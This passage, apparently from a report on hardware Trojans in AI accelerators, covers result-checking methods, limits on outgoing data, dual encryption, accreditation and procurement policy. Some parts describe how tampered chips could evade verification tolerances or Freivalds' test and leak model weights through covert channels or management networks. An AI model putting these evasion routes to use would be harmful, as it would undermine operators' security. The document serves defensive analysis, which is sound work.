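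Hossain and colleagues also describe a method that needs only one chip. The chip runs several differently written versions of a program and takes a vote on their results. A Trojan triggered by a particular sequence of instructions might affect only one version, but one triggered by the data could corrupt them all in the same way.

### A slow chip that checks a fast one

Some buyers trust a factory that can make only old-fashioned chips. Wahby and colleagues proposed pairing such a chip with a modern one. An advanced but untrusted factory makes a fast chip, the *prover*, which does the calculation. The trusted factory makes a slower chip, the *verifier*, which checks each result with less work than repeating the calculation.

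The designer first writes the calculation as layers of additions and multiplications. The verifier starts with the prover's output, which is a claim about the last layer. It sends the prover random numbers and checks the replies, which reduces this claim to one about the layer before. The two chips repeat this until the claim is about the input, which the verifier already has, so it can check that claim directly. If the output was wrong, the prover's replies will almost certainly fail one of the checks.

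For a calculation with *d* layers, *G* operations in each layer and *Y* outputs, the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong output is less than about

(log<sub>2</sub> *Y* + 5*d* log<sub>2</sub> *G*) / *p*,

where *p* is a large prime number and the chips do all their arithmetic modulo *p*. With 20 layers of 16,384 operations, 16,384 outputs and *p* = 2<sup>61</sup> − 1, this is about 6 in 10<sup>16</sup>. The guarantee holds whatever the Trojan's size, trigger or position, which no test of a finished chip can offer.

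The difficulty is that the prover has to do much more work than the calculation itself requires, at least 100,000 times as much in earlier proof systems. Wahby and colleagues chose a method better suited to hardware and relied on modern chips being far more efficient than older ones. By their figures, one multiplication takes 220 nanojoules on a 350 nm chip and 0.21 nanojoules on a 45 nm chip.

For a 1,024-point number theoretic transform, an operation common in signal processing, a 350 nm verifier and a 7 nm prover together performed about as well as a trusted 350 nm chip that did the whole calculation itself. The verifier used over 99% of the pair's energy in this case. The pair did two to three times better than the single chip for larger transforms, and about twice as well for several hundred parallel elliptic-curve multiplications, which are useful in cryptography.

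These are estimates from simulated circuits and published data, since nobody had manufactured the chips. The pair outperformed a trusted chip working alone only when the trusted factory was more than a decade behind and the calculation involved tens of thousands of operations. Even then, the pair used orders of magnitude more resources than the fast chip would have used unchecked. A buyer who trusts a modern processor would probably do better to run the calculation on that processor.

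The verifier also needs data prepared in advance, which the operator would receive periodically on a hard drive. This method is poorly suited to neural networks because it is inefficient at comparing and rounding numbers, which they do between multiplications. *Range-Arithmetic* (2025) develops proofs that cover a matrix multiplication together with the rounding that follows it.

### Freivalds' test

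Matrix multiplication makes up most of an AI model's work, and checking it can take much less computation than repeating it. Suppose an accelerator multiplies matrices *A* and *B* and returns *C*. The checker picks a random vector *r* of 0s and 1s. It multiplies *B* by *r* and then *A* by the result, and separately multiplies *C* by *r*. If *C* is correct, *A*(*Br*) equals *Cr*.

For example, let *A* have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let *B* have rows (2, 0) and (1, 2). The correct product has rows (4, 4) and (10, 8). If a Trojan changes the 8 to a 9, two of the four possible vectors expose it:

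| *r* | *A*(*Br*) | *Cr* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Missed |
| (1, 0) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | Missed |
| (0, 1) | (4, 8) | (4, 9) | Caught |
| (1, 1) | (8, 18) | (8, 19) | Caught |

The chance of missing an error is never more than half. If an entry in *C* is wrong, switching the entry of *r* that multiplies it from 0 to 1 changes the difference between *A*(*Br*) and *Cr*, so at most one of the two choices can make the difference zero.

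Each round of Freivalds' algorithm for checking a matrix product takes three multiplications of a matrix by a vector, according to *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (Ji, Mascagni and Li, 2017). For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, that is 300 million multiply-adds. Twenty rounds take 6 billion, compared with a trillion for computing the full product, and reduce the chance of missing an error to 1 in 2<sup>20</sup>, or about one in a million.

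The test must be random. An older method compares row and column sums with their expected values. Ji and colleagues give the example of a product with rows (5, 6) and (7, 6). Swapping its columns gives (6, 5) and (6, 7), which have the same sums, so the method misses the error. An attacker who knew the method could produce such errors deliberately. A Trojan with access to *r* could likewise produce errors that Freivalds' test misses, so *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) fixes the result before drawing the random numbers.

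*Maverick* (2026) points out that the test saves no computation when the accelerator multiplies a matrix by a single vector, as happens when a language model writes a reply for one user at a time. Because a finished model's weights don't change, the checker in *Slalom* (2018) can multiply *r* by the weights once and reuse the result, as long as *r* stays secret. For a weight matrix of the same size, each later check takes about 20,000 multiplications instead of 100 million.

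The checker still has to carry out or verify the steps between matrix multiplications. It also has to receive the data it checks, so its connection to the accelerator could limit its speed more than the arithmetic does.

### How rounding lets small errors through

AI accelerators normally use floating-point numbers, which keep only a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000 after rounding, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and the total rounds to 1,010.

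In Freivalds' test, *A*(*Br*) and *Cr* involve different sequences of additions, so they usually differ slightly even if the accelerator works correctly. The checker has to accept differences up to some tolerance *ε*, and a Trojan's error can hide within it. Ji and colleagues analysed a version of the test that draws the entries of *r* from a normal distribution. If one entry of *C* is wrong by *δ*, the chance of missing it in one round is

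2Φ(*ε*/|*δ*|) − 1,

where Φ(*x*) is the share of the standard normal distribution below *x*.

| Size of the error | Missed in one round | Missed in all 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times the tolerance | 8% | Practically never |
| Equal to the tolerance | 68% | 0.05% |
| Half the tolerance | 95% | 39% |
| A fifth of the tolerance | Over 99.999% | Over 99.99% |

More rounds catch errors close to the tolerance but hardly help with much smaller ones.

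Comparing results from different accelerators causes the same problem. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker could exploit it by making many small changes during a model's calculations. When tolerances were based on the largest rounding errors mathematically possible, up to 2.4% of attacks on an 8-billion-parameter language model succeeded. Tolerances based on measured differences between GPUs were 100 to 1,000 times tighter, and no attack succeeded against them.

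All four GPUs in these tests came from NVIDIA, so an operator comparing NVIDIA's chips with another company's would need new measurements and might have to accept larger differences. The tests also covered finished models, and small errors could have more effect if they accumulated during training.

Yao and colleagues also describe an efficient way to resolve a disagreement. The two sides divide the calculation into parts, find the first part where their results differ too much, and divide that part again. If the calculation has 1,000 operations and they split it into ten parts each time, they need three rounds to find the operation in dispute, and only that operation needs a closer check.

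It may be possible to avoid tolerances. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that GPUs of the same model gave bit-for-bit identical results when running the same software with the same settings, except in a few software routines that add numbers in an unpredictable order. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of several NVIDIA GPUs on an ordinary processor, and checked it on a complete pass through a 4-billion-parameter language model.

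An operator could use such a program on a trusted processor to recheck a sample of results and require an exact match. The GPU's owner would have to record how many requests the GPU handled together, because this affects the rounding. The program could miss some Trojans because, for some functions, it uses tables of answers measured on real GPUs. If every GPU gave the same wrong answer during those measurements, the error would become part of the reference. Comparing results from two GPUs of the same model also gives no protection against a Trojan in their shared mask.

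### Correct results from a chip that leaks

Perez and Pagliarini's Trojan leaks a key through the chip's power use but leaves the results correct, so it would pass every comparison, proof and matrix test described above. To limit leaks, an operator has to control the routes by which information can leave.

| Measure | Trojans it can stop | Trojans it misses |
|---|---|---|
| No connection to outside networks | Those that need remote commands or send data over the internet | Those with timers, or whose signals a nearby accomplice can measure |
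| A limit on outgoing data | Those that try to send a whole model | Those that send a short key |
| Metal shielding around the racks | Those that leak by radio | Those that hide data in permitted network traffic |
| Two encryption devices in series | One in a single device that exposes its keys | A matching pair, or one that blocks the connection |
| Circuits that monitor the chip | Those that cause an event the monitor recognises as forbidden | Those that leave the monitored signals unchanged |

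The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* combines several of these measures. It places the machines that hold model weights in isolated areas with no outside connection, and applies its hardware limit on outgoing data to each area. A limit of one megabit a second would allow about 30,000 word fragments of text a second, at four bytes each. Sending a terabyte of weights at that rate would take 93 days, or about six with the compression that Brown and colleagues achieved.

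*SL5 Standard for AI Security* notes that limiting outgoing data works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave. A laboratory's internal research system may meet that condition more easily than a public chatbot with millions of users. The operator can lower the limit by removing the model's written reasoning from its replies or by sending only summarised results. Large transfers have to travel on encrypted drives, which may make training one model across several sites impractical.

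IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* identifies three routes that the operator would have to secure to keep stolen weights from leaving: the main network, the separate network that administrators use to manage machines, and covert channels. If the operator limited only the main network, weights could still leave through the baseboard management controller.

Checking results exactly can also help against leaks. Cankaya explains that an attacker can hide a message in permitted traffic through small differences in the output that nobody can verify. If the operator can reproduce the output exactly, a chip that altered it to carry data would risk detection. The chip could still leak data by varying the timing of its replies.

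### Two encryption devices

When data has to travel between sites, the standard calls for at least two encryption devices from different suppliers. The first encrypts the data, and the second encrypts the result. If a Trojan makes the first device send its data unencrypted, the second still encrypts it. If the second device contains the Trojan, it has only encrypted data to leak. NSA likewise explains that using two layers should keep an attacker who breaks one implementation from getting through both.

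Suppose two devices from different suppliers each have an independent 1% chance of containing a Trojan. The chance that both do is 1 in 10,000. But if the suppliers bought the same encryption chip, one altered design could compromise both devices, and the chance would rise to 1%.

NSA's *CSfC Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, guidance on using commercial products to protect classified data, now allows one manufacturer to supply both layers of encryption if it can show that the layers are independent. The manufacturer has to document similarities between the layers' encryption hardware, software and development teams, and show that the supply-chain risk is no greater than with two companies. NSA still accepts products from two different manufacturers as independent. To guard against Trojans, buyers who use two manufacturers would be wise to ask both for the same information about their chips.

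Using two devices also gives a saboteur two places to cut the connection. If each device has the same 1% risk of containing a Trojan, the chance that at least one does is almost 2%.

### Monitors and encoded data

A designer can include circuits that monitor a chip during use. For example, a monitor could stop the processor if a program gained supervisor privileges without the instruction that normally grants them. This might catch Yang and colleagues' analog Trojan, which changes the privilege bit directly. But a buyer can't add a monitor to a finished chip, and a foundry that inserts a Trojan could also disable the monitor.

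Wahby and colleagues discuss a defence that doesn't require detecting the Trojan. The operator regularly turns the chip off and on, which resets any counter that a Trojan uses as a timer, and encrypts the inputs so that a secret trigger value never arrives in recognisable form. They object that calculating with encrypted inputs could take a lot of computation. An attacker could also use a sensor that measures the chip's age, which restarting the chip doesn't reset.

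Hossain and colleagues propose a less demanding form of encoding that replaces each number with its remainders after division by other numbers. With 17 and 19 as the divisors, 29 becomes (12, 10) and 27 becomes (10, 8). The chip adds the remainders for each divisor separately, without handling 29, 27 or 56 directly, and gets (5, 18), the code for the correct sum, 56.

They applied this to AES software on a simulated processor and found no trace of the original key in the processor's registers during the protected part of the program. The encoding works for addition and multiplication, but the program must decode the numbers before other operations. The method also relies on the attacker not knowing the divisors. A Trojan designed to search for the divisors, or to read the key before the program encodes it, might defeat the method.

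An operator can instead protect an encryption key by splitting it among several chips. Hossain and colleagues mention Myst, a system that does this with chips from different suppliers. It uses *threshold cryptography*, in which several devices must cooperate to use a key, so a Trojan in one chip could leak only a piece of it. An AI model's weights are harder to protect this way, because splitting every calculation so that no single chip has to be trusted adds a great deal of computation and communication.

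### Sabotage inside an isolated system

Isolation does little against sabotage. The multipliers that Heidary and Joardar simulated would wear out just as quickly in a data centre with no outside connection. A Trojan that changes a model's answers doesn't need to send out stolen data. Wrong answers take up no more space than correct ones, so they can leave through the permitted route without exceeding any limit.

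The operator therefore has to check results as well as control outgoing data. But even a perfect check can't make a broken chip work. Wahby and colleagues suggest a fail-safe, such as a switch that turns the system off, in case the untrusted chip gives wrong answers or stops responding. This prevents the operator from relying on bad results, but a saboteur who wanted to halt the work would still succeed unless the operator had enough accelerators from another supplier to continue.

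## Trusted factories, purchasing rules and security standards

Governments also try to prevent tampering by controlling who makes the chips they buy. They vet factories, ban suppliers they distrust and pay companies to build plants at home. These measures can make it less likely that someone inserts a Trojan, but most don't involve examining the chips.

### What accreditation buys

The US Defense Department accredits companies that design, manufacture, package or test chips for military systems. To become a *trusted supplier*, a company has to vet its staff, restrict access to design data and keep records that let an auditor follow each chip from one accredited company to the next.

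These rules address the lone insider in Perez and Pagliarini's attack, who opens a customer's layout file as part of the job. Vetting may reveal a motive, such as large debts. Access controls reduce the number of people who can open the file, and logs may show who changed it. The handling rules make it harder to swap a chip on its way to the customer.

Accreditation assesses a company, though, so it is only indirect evidence about the company's chips. An auditor who checks a plant's procedures would not notice a few swapped cells among billions. Vetting also sometimes fails. Edward Snowden had a top-secret clearance when he copied NSA files in 2013.

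### From IBM to a list of suppliers

The Trusted Foundry Program began when the NSA decided not to modernise its own chip plant. Around 2004 the agency set up an office to buy from a trusted commercial plant instead, according to the National Academies' *Optimizing the Air Force Acquisition Strategy of Secure and Reliable Electronic Components* (2016), the record of a workshop. IBM was the first supplier. The Defense Department opened the programme to other companies in 2007, and it grew to include designers, mask makers, packaging firms and test laboratories.

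One speaker at the workshop explained that military programmes must use accredited suppliers for custom chips. Another participant pointed out that this requirement does not cover off-the-shelf parts, which make up most of the electronics in the department's critical systems. Data-centre GPUs are off-the-shelf parts. The Air Force also gets about half of its replacement parts from grey-market sellers, which the manufacturer has not authorised.

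The programme's dependence on IBM became a problem in 2015, when IBM transferred its chip plants to GlobalFoundries, a company owned by Abu Dhabi's state investment fund. The US government approved the deal and the plants stayed where they were, but the government's main trusted foundry now had a foreign owner. The NSA later handed the purchasing office to the Defense Microelectronics Activity, the agency that accredits suppliers.

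### Why the accredited plants fell behind

The armed forces buy many kinds of chip in small numbers, while advanced plants depend on huge orders. Developing one leading chip can cost up to a billion dollars, according to the National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024). At that cost, development adds $100 to the price of each chip in an order of 10 million, but $100,000 in an order of 10,000. A plant that relied on military orders could not pay for each new generation of equipment. Even GlobalFoundries, which also had commercial customers, stopped developing its 7 nm process in 2018.

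The National Academies give AI as an example. If the department had wanted to make its own AI chips around 2018, its security rules would have limited it to 90 nm, the most advanced process the programme then supported. NVIDIA's V100 accelerator, released in 2017, used a 12 nm process. Even with access to a better plant, the department would have struggled to design a competitive chip.

An older accredited plant is still useful for simpler parts, such as an encryption device or a small chip that checks an accelerator's results. Its products should also be easier to inspect, since the blue team in Puschner and colleagues' experiment found every change to the 90 nm chip.

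### Measuring chips instead of trusting plants

By 2016 the department was planning to invest in testing and in alternatives to trusted foundries. In 2020 its officials began to describe a "zero trust" approach, in which the department buys from leading commercial plants and collects evidence about the chips. This evidence can include checks of the design files, records from the production line, electrical tests and microscope images. In 2021 the department hired Intel to give designers of military chips access to an advanced commercial process, later identified as 18A. Guidance published in 2022 sets three levels of assurance for programmable chips, with stricter checks where tampering would do more harm.

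The main argument for this approach is that it lets a department buy chips that accredited foundries don't make, such as NVIDIA's accelerators, which are designed for TSMC's plants. Measurements could also reveal tampering by a disloyal employee who had passed every background check. At the workshop, a speaker from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, argued that technical solutions are faster and cheaper than new bureaucracy.

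A Navy specialist said physical inspection is slow and expensive because it requires knowledge of the design, clean chips for comparison and extensive training. Another participant warned that the test equipment has to be trustworthy too. The foundry also supplies some of the evidence, and a dishonest foundry could falsify its production records.

How much a test result reveals depends on the test's error rates and on how common Trojans are. Suppose that one chip design in 10,000 contains a Trojan, and that a test detects half of all Trojans and raises a false alarm for 1% of clean designs. A design that passes still has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of containing a Trojan, and one that fails has only about a 1 in 200 chance, so most alarms would be false. Nobody knows how common Trojans really are, and detection rates measured on researchers' Trojans may not apply to a skilled attacker's.

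Some of this evidence will be harder to collect from chips made with Intel's 18A process, because of the power wiring on their backs.

Accreditation and chip testing work better together. Tests can catch some of what accreditation misses, and accreditation makes it harder for an attacker to learn which tests to evade. Replacing accreditation with testing would make sense only if the tests were much better than those published so far.

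### A ban on chips from three Chinese companies

From 23 December 2027, Section 5949 of the 2023 defence act will prohibit US federal agencies from buying electronics that contain certain Chinese chips. The ban currently covers chips from the foundry SMIC and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, according to Inside Government Contracts' *FAR Council Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026).

In February 2026 the FAR Council, which writes federal purchasing rules, proposed how to apply the prohibition on certain semiconductors. *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026) gives tampering as a reason for it, citing "numerous opportunities" to introduce hardware backdoors and malicious firmware during production. The council appears not to have published a final rule by early December 2026.

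Under the proposal, a seller must make a "reasonable inquiry" into where its chips come from and certify that its products contain no banned chips. It can search manufacturers' websites, use supply-chain software or ask its suppliers. If it later suspects that it has delivered a banned chip, it has 72 hours to report it, although the law would have allowed up to 60 days. Sellers who report parts that another company made are protected from civil liability.

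For critical systems, the ban extends to products that work with a device containing a banned chip. For example, an agency could not buy a ground station for a drone if the drone contained a banned chip, even if the station itself did not.

The exceptions are broad. Agencies can keep equipment they already own and buy spare parts for it. Commercial products with no alternative source are exempt until 23 December 2028, and agency heads can grant renewable waivers of up to two years. The FAR Council estimates the cost to companies and the government at $1.86 billion over ten years, including $530 million in the first year.

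An AI server could break this rule even if nothing is wrong with its GPUs. For example, a storage drive might contain YMTC's memory, or a cheap power controller might come from SMIC. Removing such parts gives companies under Chinese government pressure fewer opportunities to tamper with the server. It does not protect against a Trojan inserted at a permitted foundry, and an honest seller can unknowingly provide a false certificate if a broker has relabelled a banned chip.

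Compliance with older bans has also been difficult. In September 2026 GAO's *Telecommunications*, a report by the US Congress's auditors, called for better information sharing to enforce the rules on foreign telecommunications equipment. King & Spalding's *FY 2026 NDAA Domestic Sourcing Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity and Acquisition Reforms* reports that the 2026 defence act requires a public register by 1 January 2027, where sellers can voluntarily register and attest that their products meet sourcing rules.

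Some restrictions address dependence on China more than hidden circuits. The 2027 defence bill that the House passed in July 2026 would stop the Pentagon from buying non-commercial silicon carbide chips made in China, as Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026) reports. Its sponsor wants to counter Chinese subsidies and build up American production.

### Security rules for military AI

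Section 1513 of the 2026 defence act, which became law in December 2025, requires the Defense Department to write a security framework for the AI systems it acquires and to make contractors follow it. The framework must cover risks including counterfeit parts, poisoned data, insider threats and tampering (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025). For the most capable AI systems, the strictest requirements must give protection similar to that of national security systems, the government's category for its most sensitive computers.

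The section is unclear about how far this applies to chips. It defines covered technology as an AI system and "all associated components", and its examples include source code, model weights and training data but no hardware. The reference to counterfeit parts suggests that Congress also had hardware in mind. The department could therefore require inspections of accelerators, but the law doesn't explicitly require it to do so.

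It also sets no deadline for the framework. *CMMC for AI?*, an analysis by the law firm Crowell, notes that the department had to update Congress on its progress by 16 June 2026, and that an earlier set of cybersecurity rules for contractors took years to complete. The department must weigh the benefits of each requirement against how much it would slow AI development. It might therefore reject an expensive inspection of finished chips unless someone had already found a Trojan.

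### Public money for secure plants

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion to encourage chip manufacturing in the United States. Most of this supports commercial production. A smaller programme, Secure Enclave, is meant to produce advanced chips for the government under tighter security. In September 2024 the government awarded Intel up to $3 billion for it.

In August 2025 the US government agreed to take a stake of about 10% in Intel, paid for partly with the Secure Enclave money. Intel said it would still carry out the Secure Enclave programme. Having the government as an investor as well as a customer may reassure American officials, but it gives foreign buyers another reason to suspect Intel's chips.

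Other money goes to packaging. The National Academies describe a $3 billion NIST programme for advanced packaging and a $430 million DARPA centre for stacking and combining different chips. These could eventually reduce the need to send American wafers abroad, but they are mainly research programmes.

Nevo explains in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that companies might not pay for enough security themselves, because a backdoor planted by a foreign state for use in wartime doesn't hurt their profits in peacetime. He proposes that the government map the AI supply chain down to shipping routes, list trusted suppliers, and consider funding domestic production of the most critical parts. This is a sound argument for public spending, but it doesn't show whether a new factory would reduce the risk more than a new inspection laboratory.

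### Chinese and European rules

China has similar worries about American technology. In May 2023 its cyberspace regulator barred critical infrastructure operators from buying products made by Micron, a US memory company. The regulator cited serious security risks but published no technical evidence. In December 2023 a government testing centre published a list of "safe and reliable" processors for official use, all from Chinese companies. China later instructed state-funded data centres to use domestic AI chips, following the same policy.

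Some of the newer bans cover whole companies. In June 2026 the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies grew to 188, with a ban on direct contracts from 30 June, according to Tech Times' *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30* (2026). Ten days after that report, Hsiao (2026), in *China bars govt purchases of products from 46 US firms*, described a Chinese ban that exempts US-invested companies operating in China. A company can be listed without anyone finding a fault in its products, so the lists are poor evidence about which chips contain Trojans.

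The European Union relies more on general product rules. Its Cyber Resilience Act, most of which applies from December 2027, requires makers of digital products to assess security risks and take care when using other companies' components. Tamper-resistant processors are among the products that face stricter assessment. These rules should improve firmware security and the handling of known flaws, but they don't require anyone to compare a chip with its layout file. The EU's Chips Act of 2023 aims to attract €43 billion of public and private investment, mainly to secure Europe's chip supply.

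### The draft SL5 standard

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* goes further than these laws, though it is voluntary and still a draft. It is named after the fifth of five security levels that RAND, a US research organisation, defined for AI developers. This level is meant to withstand the most capable states. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes the group behind the standard as a project of a nonprofit, with participants from AI companies, chip providers and data centres. The group aims to let AI developers reach the fifth level within months of deciding to do so.

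Version 0.1, from March 2026, assumes an attack comparable to the work of 1,000 experts over several years, with a budget of up to $1 billion and help from a state's existing spy networks. It also assumes that the experts' knowledge is years ahead of published research. Such an attacker could afford dozens of complete mask sets and pay people at several companies along the supply chain.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* acknowledges that someone who modifies a chip during manufacture can install a backdoor that bypasses every other protection. But its controls are much better suited to finding swapped parts and faulty security features than a dormant Trojan:

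| Control | What the draft asks for | Could it find a dormant Trojan? |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier diversity | More than one source for critical parts, where the market allows | No, but it limits how many machines one altered design can affect |
| Sample testing | Tests of an accelerator's memory isolation, attestation and firmware checks | Only if the Trojan already disturbs one of these functions |
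| Physical inspection | X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests before first use and periodically afterwards | Possibly a large one, but ordinary X-ray machines can't show individual logic cells |
| Tamper protection | Sensors that detect physical attacks and may erase secrets | No, if the foundry inserted it |
| Supplier reviews | Background checks on key developers, and security terms passed down to subcontractors | No, but they may deter or expose an insider |

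The draft tells chip companies to use anti-tamper technology during design and manufacture, but doesn't specify which. For most of the other supply-chain controls, it refers readers to NIST's general guidance. It sets no sample size. Under supply-chain security, its appendix of open questions lists only problems with screening data. The appendix omits the problem of checking all the silicon in an AI accelerator, which nobody has a practical way to do.

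A later version of the draft could require examining a few randomly chosen accelerators under a microscope and comparing them with their layout file. An AI company can't arrange this alone, because the chip's designer holds the file. The draft already advises AI companies to negotiate security features before a new accelerator goes to the foundry. In the same negotiations, they could ask the designer to give them or an independent laboratory access to the file.

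AI companies mostly cannot use accredited factories. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* notes that private companies can use the Trusted Foundry Program only when working for the government. Even with permission, an AI company would need an accredited plant that could make its accelerators.

### What domestic production changes

Moving production home removes one important threat, because a foreign government has much less power over a plant outside its own territory. The home government can also inspect the plant, demand its records and prosecute anyone it catches tampering.

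Even at a plant in the United States, a foreign intelligence service can recruit or blackmail a local employee. TSMC's plant in Arizona belongs to a Taiwanese company, so pressure on the company's headquarters could also affect the plant's work. If engineers abroad prepare the layout files or masks, an attacker could alter the design before it reaches the American plant.

A domestic plant also uses imported machines. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits on wafers, and companies in Austria and Japan make most of the machines that draw advanced masks. Most production equipment treats the whole wafer alike and has no information about the circuit's function. A saboteur could use it to weaken transistors but couldn't easily use it to add a targeted Trojan. The mask-drawing machine is a more attractive target because it handles the complete pattern.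 Someone who controlled its software could change a few shapes, although the later mask inspection might reveal them.

Chips made in the United States may still be packaged abroad, as with the first Blackwell wafer from Arizona. For a buyer worried about tampering during packaging or shipping, an American packaging plant might help more than another American foundry.

Domestic production also reassures only those who trust the government of the country where the chips are made. A chip made in Arizona would not reassure a Chinese laboratory that distrusts the American government. Even if each country insisted on using its own factories, two rivals monitoring an agreement on AI would still need some chips that both could accept.

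A government that pays for a plant can set conditions besides its location. It could require the foundry to keep the mask data, let inspectors choose finished chips at random, and give them the exact recipe for its legitimate layout changes so that they could check the masks against the designer's file. These conditions would help expose an insider of any nationality, and they could apply to a plant abroad if its owner agreed.
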